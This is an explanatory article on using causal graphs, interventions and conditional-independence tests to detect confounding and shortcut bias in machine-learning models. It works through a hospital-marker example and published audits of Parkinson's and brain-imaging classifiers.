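# Causal graphs for diagnosing confounding bias in learned models

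## Causal graphs, interventions and two kinds of confounding

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label from whatever features of its training examples predict it well, including some that have little to do with what the label records. Suppose one hospital sees many patients with a disease, another sees few, and each prints its own marker on its X-rays. A model trained on images from both can predict the disease well by reading the marker. The hospital is then a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables (here the marker and the disease) that makes them associated without either causing the other. Confounding bias in a learned model is a dependence that arises in this way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) mentions medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality when diagnosing pneumonia or dementia.

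More test data from the same two hospitals will not expose the problem, because the marker predicts the disease there too. An auditor needs to compare the model with what would happen to the disease if someone changed only the marker. A causal graph provides this comparison. Researchers have used such graphs to test whether a model's predictions have the independences they should have, to change the concepts behind an input, to change input features directly, and to examine a model's internal representations. All of this work uses the same few ideas, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to put into their present form.

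### Arrows and equations

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams like this in the 1920s, and *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains why he needed them. Let x be the severity of a disease, y the severity of a symptom, and u everything else that affects the symptom, so that y = βx + u. Solving this equation for x makes it look as if the symptom causes the disease. An arrow from the disease to the symptom rules out that reading.

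Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another, while drawing one only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be small when its strength is estimated from data.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define it as having four parts: background variables, which are determined by factors outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which gives its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function describes a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Statisticians also use a rival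 notation of "potential outcomes", the values an outcome would take under each treatment. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare this notation with structural equations and graphs and conclude that the three often lead to compatible or complementary insights.

A small invented example makes all this concrete. There are two hospital populations, H = 1 and H = 0, and equally many patients come from each. The disease Y affects 90% of patients in population 1 and 10% in population 0. A printed marker M matches the population 95% of the time, so M = 1 usually means H = 1. The disease causes a lesion L, which appears in 80% of the ill and in 20% of the healthy. The graph is

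M ← H → Y → L

and there are no other arrows. The equation for Y could be the following: draw a random number evenly between 0 and 1, and let Y equal 1 if the number falls below 0.9 (in population 1) or below 0.1 (in population 0). Similar equations, each with its own independent random number, would generate M and L.

Three small patterns make up every path in a causal graph, and two of them are the chain and the fork. In the chain H → Y → L, Y is a mediator because the population (H) affects the lesion (L) only through the disease (Y). In the fork M ← H → Y, H makes M and Y associated although neither affects the other. Holding Y fixed in the chain, or H in the fork, removes the association between the two outer variables.

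A collider, a variable with two causes on the path, behaves the opposite way. Its causes may be independent but become associated after conditioning on it. Pearl illustrates this with two independent fair coins. Once a witness reports that at least one shows tails, if the first turns out to show heads, the second must show tails. In the hospital example, marker and lesion are independent within a single population. If an archive keeps only images that have a marker or a lesion, every archived image without a marker shows a lesion, so the two become strongly associated. Selecting data can therefore create an association without a common cause.

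The general rule for reading independences off a graph is *d-separation*. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S. In the hospital graph, the only path between M and L is M ← H → Y → L, which has no collider, so conditioning on either H or Y blocks it. The graph therefore implies that marker and lesion are independent among the ill and among the healthy, which hospital records could contradict.

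### Seeing the marker and setting it

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. It cuts the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the equations, the constant x replaces the function for X. The effect on probabilities is just as simple. When the background variables are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

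P(h, m, y, l) = P(h) P(m | h) P(y | h) P(l | y)

Setting the marker removes the factor that used to determine it:

P(h, y, l | do(M = m)) = P(h) P(y | h) P(l | y)

This is the truncated factorisation, which *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes is also called the g-formula or the manipulated density. Summing over the populations and the lesion gives a probability of disease after the intervention of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The marker has no effect on the disease, because the value m does not appear on the right-hand side and the probability is therefore 0.5 whether the intervention adds the marker to every image or erases it.

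Observation gives a very different picture. Of the patients whose image has the marker, 95% come from population 1, and so

P(Y=1 | M=1) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

By the same calculation, P(Y=1 | M=0) is 0.14. The probability of disease is therefore 0.72 higher when we observe M=1 than when we observe M=0, but setting the marker ourselves has no effect on it.

An investigator who cannot stamp markers at random can sometimes still recover the effect from records. The association between M and Y travels along a *back-door path*, a path between the two that starts with an arrow into M. Pearl's back-door criterion tells the investigator which variables to hold fixed in order to estimate the effect of X on Y. The set S must contain no descendant of X, and it must block every back-door path. If it meets both conditions, then

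P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σₛ P(Y=y | X=x, S=s) P(S=s).

H meets these conditions here. The disease rate is 0.9 in population 1 and 0.1 in population 0, with or without the marker. Averaging over the two populations gives 0.5 in both cases, so the effect is zero, which agrees with the truncated factorisation. The average weights each population by P(S=s), its share of all patients. The raw comparison is wrong because it uses the shares among patients who have the marker.

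Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. In one of Pearl's graphs, a variable Z₃ directly influences both treatment and response, so an investigator needs to adjust for it. But two other variables, Z₁ and Z₂, both cause Z₃, which makes it a collider on another path. Adjusting for Z₃ alone therefore closes one back-door path but opens another. Adjusting for Z₁ or Z₂ as well closes the second path. In some graphs, no set of measured variables meets the back-door criterion, but the effect can still be recovered, for example in two steps through a measured mediator. The do-calculus, a set of three algebraic rules, covers such cases. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that it is complete, meaning that if repeated use of the rules cannot remove the do-expression, the observed distribution and the graph together do not determine the effect.

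The discussion so far assumed that the graph was known. Suppose the records contain only the marker and the disease, not the hospital. The graph M ← H → Y fits these records perfectly, but so does M → Y, in which the marker causes the disease. The first implies an effect of zero and the second an effect of 0.72, and no number of further records would show which is right. Pearl concludes more generally that confounding has no purely statistical definition. Many textbooks used to define a confounder roughly as a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl's counterexample is a mediator, which fits that definition but is part of the effect the investigator wants to measure.

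Bareinboim and colleagues place these questions in a hierarchy of three layers. Association concerns what we can infer about Y from seeing X, and intervention concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X. Counterfactuals concern how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out had X been different. They prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from a lower layer do not determine the answers at higher layers.

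Even a correct graph with correct interventional probabilities may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. For example, we might ask whether a patient from population 1 who is ill would also have been ill in population 0. Under the equation given above, the patient's random number lies below 0.9, and the chance that it also lies below 0.1 is one in nine, or about 0.11. If the equation for population 0 instead made people ill when the number lies *above* 0.9, the disease rate there would still be 10% and every interventional probability would stay the same, but the chance that this patient would have been ill there would be zero. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* makes the related point that causal graphs do not directly represent counterfactual outcomes. They describe hypothetical interventions on their variables.

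### The trained model as a node

The graphs so far don't include a model. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, add one by treating the prediction as a new variable, separate from the target, whose parents are all the model's inputs. The model's coefficients give the strength of the new arrows. The same intervention can then affect the prediction and the target differently, and generally does unless the inputs are exactly the target's causes. They warn against reading a medical classifier's coefficients as advice, because a medicine's dose may have a large coefficient for "healthy" even when raising a particular patient's dose may do harm.

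In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2024) define a "predictive graph", in which the only edge allowed between an input and the prediction is an arrow from the input to the prediction. Changing a prediction cannot change the inputs that produced it, and only the inputs can affect the prediction, so an input and the prediction have no hidden common cause. They call an input a direct cause of the prediction if setting it, with all other inputs held fixed, changes the prediction. Their example is a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. The prescription has no effect on the symptom in their ordinary medical graph, but it may well affect the *predicted* symptom in the model's graph.

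In the hospital example the model takes M and L and returns a score f, so the full graph is M ← H → Y → L together with M → f ← L. Suppose training has found the best possible predictor, the true probability of disease given the two inputs. The marker alone gives odds of disease of 0.86 to 0.14, or 6.1 to 1. Because marker and lesion are independent given the disease, these odds can be multiplied by the lesion's likelihood ratio. A lesion is four times as common in the ill as in the healthy, so finding one raises the odds to 24.6 to 1 and the probability to 0.96. The other scores are calculated in the same way.

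| Marker M | Lesion L | Share of images | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Suppose an auditor erases the marker and leaves the lesion unchanged. This lowers f from 0.96 to 0.39 when a lesion is present and from 0.61 to 0.04 when there is none, a drop of about 0.57 in both cases. The edit has no effect on the disease. The difference between the edit's effect on f and its effect on the disease is the model's confounding bias with respect to the marker.

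An auditor can find the effect of M on f by running the model twice, whereas finding the effect of M on Y took records of H and a defensible graph. Counterfactuals about single images are also easy, since f contains no randomness and the marker does not affect the lesion. For example, an image that scored 0.61 would have scored 0.04 without its marker. Chen and Bhatia show that recorded predictions also suffice if every combination of inputs occurs, because an input is a direct cause exactly when the prediction depends on it given all the other inputs. This soon becomes impractical with many inputs, since a hundred binary inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A real X-ray model also takes pixels rather than two separate variables, so changing only the marker takes extra work.

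The bias arose even though training worked as intended. No function of M and L predicts better than f on data from these two hospitals, and a training procedure that minimises average error is supposed to find f. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower error on data that resemble the training data.

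Relying on the marker does harm when the populations change. Suppose the hospital diagnoses disease when the score is above 0.5. Both scores with a marker are above this threshold and both scores without one are below it, so the diagnosis depends only on the marker. Its accuracy is 0.86 on the training populations, but falls to 0.50 if the two populations come to have equal disease rates and to 0.14 if their rates swap. A rule that uses only the lesion has an accuracy of 0.80 in all three situations, so it is less accurate than f on the training populations but more accurate after either change.

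A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern in models that learned it from data. Shape determines the label, while colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rises to 0.98, the trained model's accuracy climbs towards 99% on the training data and falls to 14% on the test data. A predictor that uses shape alone stays near 85% on both. A complete reversal is close to the worst case for a model that relies on a shortcut, and milder shifts reduce accuracy less, as in the equal-rates case.

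### When using a non-cause is legitimate

Unlike the marker, the lesion is something a model can respond to without being biased, even though it does not affect the target. Removing the lesion from an image, or even from a patient, does not cure the disease that produced it. In the graph, do(L) cuts the arrow from Y to L and leaves Y unchanged.

| Variable | Difference in P(Y=1) when seen | Difference in P(Y=1) when set | Difference in f when set |
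|---|---|---|---|
| Marker M | 0.72 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Lesion L | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The lesion and the marker both predict the disease, neither affects it, and the model responds to both. An auditor who compared only the numbers in these two rows would have to object to the model's use of the lesion as well as the marker, even though an X-ray model is supposed to read lesions. The difference is that the disease produces the lesion, whereas the marker is connected to the disease only through the hospital.

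*Anticausal prediction* means predicting a cause from its effects. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues introduced the term in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) and argued that the practice is widespread in machine learning. In their example, a person's intention to write the digit 7 produces the image, so a digit classifier infers a cause from its effect. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, as when a model predicts how a cell will splice a genetic sequence.

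The causal direction between X and Y affects which conditional distribution stays stable. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning cause into effect is independent of how common each cause is. In causal prediction from X to Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), so there is no reason for it to change when the distribution of X changes. In anticausal prediction, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) shifts whenever the frequency of Y does.

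A legitimate feature can also mislead after a shift, as the lesion-only model shows. In training, a lesion means disease with probability 0.80. Suppose the disease then falls to 10% in both populations. It still produces lesions at the old rates, but a lesion now means disease with probability 0.31, so a model that continues to report 0.80 badly overstates the risk. Its accuracy remains 0.80, lower than if it called everyone healthy. The score is easy to correct using Bayes' rule, the unchanged P(L|Y) and the new disease rate. Correcting a marker-based score would require an auditor to relearn how disease and markers are distributed across hospitals. The lesion correction assumes that P(L|Y) is stable, which would be false if a new scanner showed lesions less clearly.

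Whether a model's use of the marker counts as bias depends on the task. In the example, the populations really do differ in how much disease they have, and doctors take such base rates into account all the time. A model that uses the marker to infer where a patient comes from makes fewer errors as long as the populations stay the same. For planning beds at these two hospitals next month, using the marker is harmless and perhaps useful. It is a defect in a diagnostic tool that other hospitals will buy, or in one that is supposed to report what the image shows about the patient's lungs. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about a standard test case in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds and uses the background instead of the bird. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

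The graph shows the paths that connect a feature to the target, but the auditor has to decide which of them the model may use. A learned model has confounding bias when its output or internal representation depends on a variable because of a confounded association in the training data, and that dependence doesn't correspond to any path the auditor accepts. In the hospital, an auditor of a diagnostic tool accepts Y → L and rejects M ← H → Y, so the 0.57 for the marker is bias and the 0.36 for the lesion is not.

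### Confounding in the model and confounding in the audit

The hospital can also confound an audit of the model. Suppose a second model outputs the probability of disease given the lesion alone, which is 0.80 with a lesion and 0.20 without. An auditor who groups its scores by marker finds an average of 0.63 on images with the marker and 0.37 on images without it. This difference arises because marked images come mostly from the population with more disease and therefore more lesions. It makes the model appear to use the marker, even though editing the marker would not change any score.

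This is a *confounded explanation*, which credits a model's output to a concept that is only correlated with what the model uses. The error can also make a flawed model look sound. A third model uses only the marker and outputs 0.86 or 0.14. Its average score is 0.66 on images with a lesion and 0.34 on images without, so an auditor might think it has learned to use the lesion. For the model f, which uses both inputs, scores differ by an average of 0.72 between images with and without the marker, but the marker's true effect on the score is 0.57. The other 0.15 comes through the lesion, along the path M ← H → Y → L → f.

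A confounded model is biased in what it computes, and examining it more carefully doesn't remove the bias. A confounded explanation is a mistake about what the model computes, and the model itself may be sound. The two are easy to confuse because the same common cause in the same data can produce both, but they need different remedies. More varied training data may help with the bias, while correcting the explanation requires intervening on the model's inputs or adjusting along the paths that lead into them.

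*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first looks for attributes associated with the label in the data and then for the subset that the trained model relies on. It formally defines an attribute as spurious if knowing it changes the probability of the label. Legitimate evidence, such as a lesion in a medical scan, also meets this condition, so investigators need other grounds for deciding which attributes are suspect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that research on the inner workings of models often uses the language of intervention to describe purely associational evidence. For example, being able to predict from one layer of a language model whether the model will refuse a request supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. Showing that the layer causes the refusal requires intervening on it.

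The word "confounder" is another source of confusion, because much of machine learning uses it for the feature that the model wrongly uses, such as the printed marker in the hospital example. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning and calling the feature a *shortcut*. A shortcut is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data through a non-causal association and stops predicting it when that association changes. In the hospital example, H is the confounder and M is the shortcut. In their bird example, the bird's own characteristics are the confounder, since they influence both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, and the background is the shortcut.

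Papers still use "confounder" in different senses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives each image a "confounder label" that records whether a watermark or similar artefact is present, a term it chooses over the older "artifact label" because it is more general. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) instead adopts the causal definition and warns that using the word imprecisely creates ambiguity and undermines model interpretation.

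Calling the marker the confounder wrongly suggests that erasing it would remove the confounding. The hospital may leave other traces in the image, such as the grain of its scanner or the way its staff position patients, and a model retrained on images without markers can pick up any of these. The back-door formula also requires adjusting for the common cause, which is the hospital H. Adjusting for H shows that marker and disease are unrelated. If the marker M is held fixed instead, disease still varies with the hospital, at 0.9 against 0.1, as before.

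Not every shortcut has a confounder behind it, though the loose usage also suggests this. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* names selection bias and reverse causation as other sources of non-causal dependence, and the archive that kept only images with a marker or a lesion was a case of selection. Steinmann and colleagues add the chain A → B → C, where a model can predict B from C very well with no common cause, until someone intervenes on B. In the hospital, this would happen if doctors cured the disease with a drug that left the old lesions in place, because the model would still predict disease from the lesions.

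## Testing predictions against the independences a graph implies

In the hospital example, marker and lesion are independent given the disease. A model that uses only lesions should therefore give ill patients the same average score whether or not their images have a marker, and the same goes for healthy patients. An auditor can check this with the predictions, the true labels and a record of which images have the marker.

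| Model | Average score, all images (marker / no marker) | Ill only | Healthy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (marker and lesion) | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.89 / 0.32 | 0.68 / 0.11 |
| Lesion only | 0.63 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Marker only | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.14 |

A test that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly flag the lesion-only model. Within each diagnosis, the gap between that model's two averages disappears, while the gap for f is 0.57. f fell by the same amount when the auditor erased the marker from an image. The numbers agree because holding the diagnosis Y fixed blocks the only back-door path from the marker to the score, so in this graph the records alone are enough to find the effect of erasing the marker.

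An auditor working from records doesn't have to retrain the model, see inside it or produce convincing edited X-rays, and can audit a vendor's product from its stored outputs. The auditor also doesn't have to know about the marker, because testing the score against the hospital would expose the problem. Among ill patients, f averages 0.86 for those from population 1 and 0.35 for those from population 0. The same test could catch a model that relies on other traces of the hospital.

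### How the score enters the graph

*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) develops a general version of this check for phone apps that diagnose disease. In the main example, the label Y is Parkinson's disease, the confounder A is age, and the features X come from the phone's motion sensor. Parkinson's makes walking difficult (Y → X), older people tend to walk more slowly (A → X), and age raises the risk of the disease (A → Y). Recruitment links age and disease in a second way. Younger people sign up more readily because they know the technology, and people with the disease do so because they have a personal reason to. Age and disease both affect enrolment, so enrolment is a collider, and a dataset of only enrolled people conditions on it.

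The model is trained on the labels and features of one group of people, then computes a score R from the features of another group. Age A is not an input, so it can affect the score only through the features X. The auditor can therefore omit the features from the graph, shortening A → X → R to A → R and Y → X → R to Y → R. Among the three remaining variables, d-separation gives the independences the graph implies. To conclude that every other pair is dependent, the auditor must also assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, such as one that arises because two paths cancel out.

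| Situation | A and Y | R and Y | R and A | R and Y, given A | R and A, given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent |
| Fully confounded (Y has no effect on X) | dependent | dependent | dependent | **independent** | dependent |
| Residualised features | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent | **independent** |
| Matched or weighted data | **independent** | dependent | dependent | dependent | dependent |

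The last two rows describe what should happen if an adjustment for confounding succeeds. Residualisation fits each feature to age and keeps only what age doesn't explain, which should remove the arrow from A to R. Matching keeps ill and healthy people of similar ages, and inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people whose age is unusual for their group. Both are meant to remove the association between age and disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues take the graph as given and use the tests to check whether an adjustment has produced the expected pattern.

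In matched data, the score still depends on age among people with the same diagnosis, because older people still walk more slowly. But the model could not have learned to use age as a substitute for disease, since age did not predict disease in its training data. The remaining dependence is not confounding bias as defined here, although an auditor who tested only whether R and A are independent given Y would still object to it.

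### The Parkinson's data

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the tests to mPower, a phone-based study of Parkinson's disease. They used 50 features that a deep-learning model had extracted from the motion data of 796 people with the disease and 3,148 without it. They trained random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on 30 random splits of the data, without adjusting for age and with each of three age adjustments.

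Without adjustment, all five relations were present, so age was confounding the predictions. Matching produced the pattern expected of a successful adjustment, and a second test based on distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships, indicated that age and disease had become independent. Weighting seemed to work when judged by rank correlations, but the second test still found an association between age and disease in every split, so some of the age confounding remained.

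Residualising the features failed, as all five relations were still present. A developer could easily have thought it had worked, because the classifier separated ill from healthy people better than it had with no adjustment. The four features that had mattered least to the original forest now mattered most, and they had the strongest nonlinear relationships with age. The worst of them was always 0 or 1. Subtracting a straight-line function of age from such a feature leaves a number that shifts slightly with every year of age. That number has zero linear correlation with age, but a random forest can split on the small shifts and recover the age.

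The 2023 paper *Confound-leakage* recommends comparing a model's performance before and after removing a confounder, and investigating any improvement. It also suggests shuffling the features before removing the confounder. Shuffling destroys any information the features carry about the label, so if the model can still predict the label, the removal step has probably leaked information about the confounder into the features.

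### Shuffling labels within levels of the confounder

Chaibub Neto's group had earlier recommended a different method, restricted permutation, which part of the 2019 paper corrects. If the confounder is sex, the auditor shuffles the labels separately among the women and among the men. The shuffled labels Y\* and the features both keep their association with sex, so any association left between features and labels seems to measure the confounder's contribution.

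It measures too much. Chaibub Neto and colleagues show this for linear models, using Wright's path coefficients, which give the strength of each arrow when every variable has a variance of 1. The association between a feature and the label has two parts, θ_XY from the label's own effect on the feature and θ_XA θ_YA from the confounder. After restricted shuffling, the average association is

E[Cov(X, Y\*)] = Cov(X, A) Cov(Y, A) / Var(A) = θ_XA θ_YA + θ_XY θ_YA²

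The second term is the bias. The feature is correlated with the confounder partly because the confounder affects the label, which affects the feature (A → Y → X). Shuffling within levels of A preserves that correlation.

In the hospital example, the method gives the right answer for the marker, which the disease does not affect. The arrow from H to M has a coefficient of 0.9 and the arrow from H to Y has one of 0.8, so the shuffled association is 0.72, and all of the marker's association with the disease comes from the hospital. For the lesion, the correct answer is zero because there is no arrow from H to L. But the arrow from Y to L has a coefficient of 0.6, so the method returns 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38. An auditor would attribute well over half of the lesion's legitimate association with the disease (0.60) to the hospital.

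The estimate is unbiased only if the label has no effect on the features or the confounder has no association with the label. In the first case a diagnostic model has nothing legitimate to learn, and in the second there is no confounding to measure. Chaibub Neto and colleagues still consider the method safe for tasks they regard as purely associational, such as computer vision. That reasoning would not apply to an X-ray model whose images show damage done by the disease.

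Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, still use restricted permutations to decide which variables a predictive model should adjust for. They reasonably object to removing every measured covariate on the assumption that this can do no harm. But where a disease affects the features, a measure based on the average result after shuffling may exaggerate the confounding and lead to unnecessary adjustment.

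### The partial and full confounder tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) reports simulations of partial Spearman correlation, the standard way to correlate ranks while holding a third variable fixed. The method too often indicated dependence where there was none, even when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution or a straight-line relationship. Predictions often depart from both, because the penalties used to limit overfitting can distort them. This casts some doubt on the mPower study's rank correlations that held age or diagnosis fixed. The evidence that residualisation failed is still convincing, because the features that caused the failure show how information about age got through.

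Spisak proposes two tests. The *partial confounder test* has the null hypothesis that the prediction ŷ is independent of the confounder c given the label y, which means that the model has no confounding bias. The *full confounder test* has the null hypothesis that ŷ is independent of y given c, which means that the model's success comes entirely from the confounder. Both are available in a Python package, mlconfound. The partial test works as follows:

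1. Estimate q(c | y), the distribution of the confounder at each value of the label. For a numerical confounder, Spisak fits a smooth curve with normally distributed noise around it (a generalised additive model), and for a categorical one a multinomial logistic regression.
2. Make many shuffled copies of the confounder, 1,000 by default, choosing each ordering π with a probability proportional to the product of q(c_π(i) | yᵢ) over all cases i. The copies then have the same relation to the label as the original confounder but no further relation to the prediction.
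3. Compute R², the share of variance explained, between the predictions and the original confounder, and again between the predictions and each copy.
4. Take as the p-value the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the original's.

There are far too many orderings to list, so the second step uses a sampler that Berrett and colleagues published in 2020. It repeatedly pairs up cases at random and decides whether to swap their confounder values. The odds of swapping cases i and j are

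q(c_j | yᵢ) q(cᵢ | y_j) / [q(cᵢ | yᵢ) q(c_j | y_j)]

In the hospital example, two ill patients swap marker values half the time. If one patient is ill and has a marker, and the other is healthy and has none, a swap is much less likely. Markers appear on 86% of ill patients' images and 14% of healthy patients', so the odds of a swap are 0.14² to 0.86², or about 1 to 38. Swaps that would weaken the link between marker and disease are therefore rare, while the reverse swap, which strengthens it, nearly always happens.

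If the confounder and the prediction are related only through the label, and the relationships are linear, the R² between them is the product of R²(y, c) and R²(y, ŷ). This product roughly predicts the R² in the shuffled copies. In the worked example that comes with mlconfound, an unbiased model has values of 0.187 and 0.211, so the predicted R² is 0.039. The median across the shuffled copies is 0.040, and the observed value is 0.032 (p = 0.76). For the lesion-only hospital model, the observed and expected values are both 0.19. For f, they are 0.83 and 0.32, so the test would reject the hypothesis of no bias with a reasonable number of patients.

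The full test instead shuffles the labels, using their estimated distribution at each value of the confounder. The marker-only model gives 0.86 to every image with a marker, whether the patient is ill or healthy, so the test would find no evidence that the model had learned anything else. Among images with a marker, f gives an average of 0.89 to the ill and 0.68 to the healthy, so the test would reject the hypothesis that the marker alone explains its predictions. A low p-value is therefore a good sign in this test, unlike in the partial test, where it is a bad one.

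Spisak also considers a third hypothesis, that the label is independent of the confounder given the prediction, but sees little diagnostic use for it. In the hospital example, f satisfies this independence precisely because it contains all the information the marker provides about the disease.

The two tests assume nothing about how the predictions are distributed, because they don't model the predictions. They do rely on a good model of how the confounder and the label are related, but researchers usually understand that relationship better than they understand a network's outputs. The tests also need no retraining, so an auditor can repeat them on new data with more measured confounders. Spisak does this with an autism classifier trained at one site, checking it at another for bias from head motion and fluid intelligence.

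### How much bias the partial test can find

When a confounder explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions, the partial test detected it in 94–100% of runs with 1,000 simulated cases and in at least 84% with 500. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it in 75–98% of runs. The false positive rate stayed near the intended 5% except when the data were extremely skewed.

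Small audits can easily miss a modest bias. The preprint of the same work, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), gives detection rates for its simulations. With 50 cases, the test found the 4% confounder in only 7–44% of runs, depending on how strongly the other variables were related. A high p-value from 50 cases is therefore very weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

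Spisak then tested models that predict personal characteristics from functional connectivity, a measure of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One set predicted fluid intelligence for 999 people in the Human Connectome Project (HCP), and the other predicted autism diagnoses for 866 people in a multi-centre collection called ABIDE. Each model used raw features, features cleaned by feature regression (another name for residualisation), or features cleaned by COMBAT, which removes differences between batches of data. The table gives R² values, with p-values from the partial test in brackets.

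| Data and confounder | Confounder and label | Confounder and prediction, raw | After feature regression | After COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP, acquisition batch | 0.032 | 0.071 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (1.0) | 0.013 (0.65) |
| HCP, age group | 0.011 | 0.034 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (0.95) | 0.005 (0.16) |
| ABIDE, imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 (<0.0001) | 0.004 (1.0) | 0.050 (0.009) |
| ABIDE, head motion | 0.028 | 0.111 (<0.0001) | 0.002 (0.51) | 0.002 (0.59) |

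All the raw models were biased. The raw autism model is the most striking, since its predictions were more strongly associated with the imaging centre (0.169) than with the diagnosis (0.126). If the centre had affected the predictions only through the diagnosis, its association with them would have been about 0.002 by the rough calculation above. The bias from acquisition batch in the HCP data had attracted little attention before. The raw model predicted higher intelligence for later batches, possibly because the kind of person who volunteered changed as the project became better known.

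Cleaning usually helped, but COMBAT left a detectable bias from the imaging centre. After feature regression, the test detected none of the four biases, even though the same technique had failed on the mPower data. A likely reason is that Spisak used linear models, which can't fit the curved relationships in the residuals that the random forests used.

The 2021 preprint reported a much worse result for feature regression. Regressing head motion out of the autism features raised the R² between predictions and motion from 0.111 to 0.359 and reversed the direction of the relationship. The R² between predictions and diagnosis fell to 0.02, and the full test (p = 0.1) could not rule out that the model relied on motion alone. The published version reports 0.002 instead of 0.359, so the preprint's figure is no longer good evidence that regression can make confounding worse, although the mPower study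 still is.

The partial test can also reject when the model has learned no shortcut, because head motion degrades the scan itself. Even if a developer had trained the autism model on people matched for motion, its predictions could vary with motion among people with the same diagnosis, just as the matched Parkinson's scores vary with age, and the test would reject. To tell this apart from a learned shortcut, an auditor has to know whether motion and diagnosis were associated in the training data.

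### Recent uses and refinements

Brain-imaging researchers have since adopted the tests. Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues, including Spisak, applied them in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) to models that predict behavioural measures from the brain's wiring. The suspected confounder was the total volume inside the skull. None of the models relied on it entirely, but most were partly biased by it.

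In *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models on brain scans from 28,088 people in the UK Biobank to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring. Accuracy was poor, ranging from 0.50 (chance) to 0.59. In the partial test, age and sex biased the best models for every trait except chronotype (whether someone is a morning or an evening person). In the full test, none of the models depended on age and sex alone.

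Raimondo and colleagues also trained models only on age and sex, and for most traits these did about as well as the models trained on brain scans. The full test's result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. With so many people, even a trace of other information is enough for the test to reject. A p-value doesn't measure how much a model has learned beyond the confounder, so it is useful to also compare the model with one trained only on the confounder.

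All these tests face a statistical difficulty. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence can control false positives for every continuous distribution and still detect dependence better than chance. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate the difficulty with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two are independent given the third variable, but because no one would think to look at that digit, they appear to be related for some other reason.

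This matters much less when the label is a diagnosis than when it is an intelligence score. If the label takes only a few values, an auditor can split the data by label and run an ordinary independence test in each group, as in the hospital example. With a continuous label, there may be only one person at each exact value, so the auditor has to estimate how the other variables change with it. A study by He and colleagues found that widely used tests that do this by regression had false-positive rates of 0.21 and 0.10 in two simulated settings. These tests use two regressions, and similar errors in both can look like dependence between the variables. Collecting more test data makes this worse unless the regressions also improve, because even a small error becomes statistically significant in a larger sample.

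Tests can also miss dependence. He and colleagues construct a case in which two variables are positively related at some values of a third and negatively related at others, so the average is zero and a test based on it doesn't detect the dependence. The R² in Spisak's test would also miss the effect of a confounder that raised predictions for people with low scores and lowered them equally for people with high ones.

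*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) groups cases with similar values of the conditioning variable into data-adaptive bins and shuffles only within each bin. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) proves that ordinary shuffling, which ignores the conditioning variable, can also give the right false-positive rate in large samples for certain test statistics, if the fitted regressions are sufficiently well behaved.

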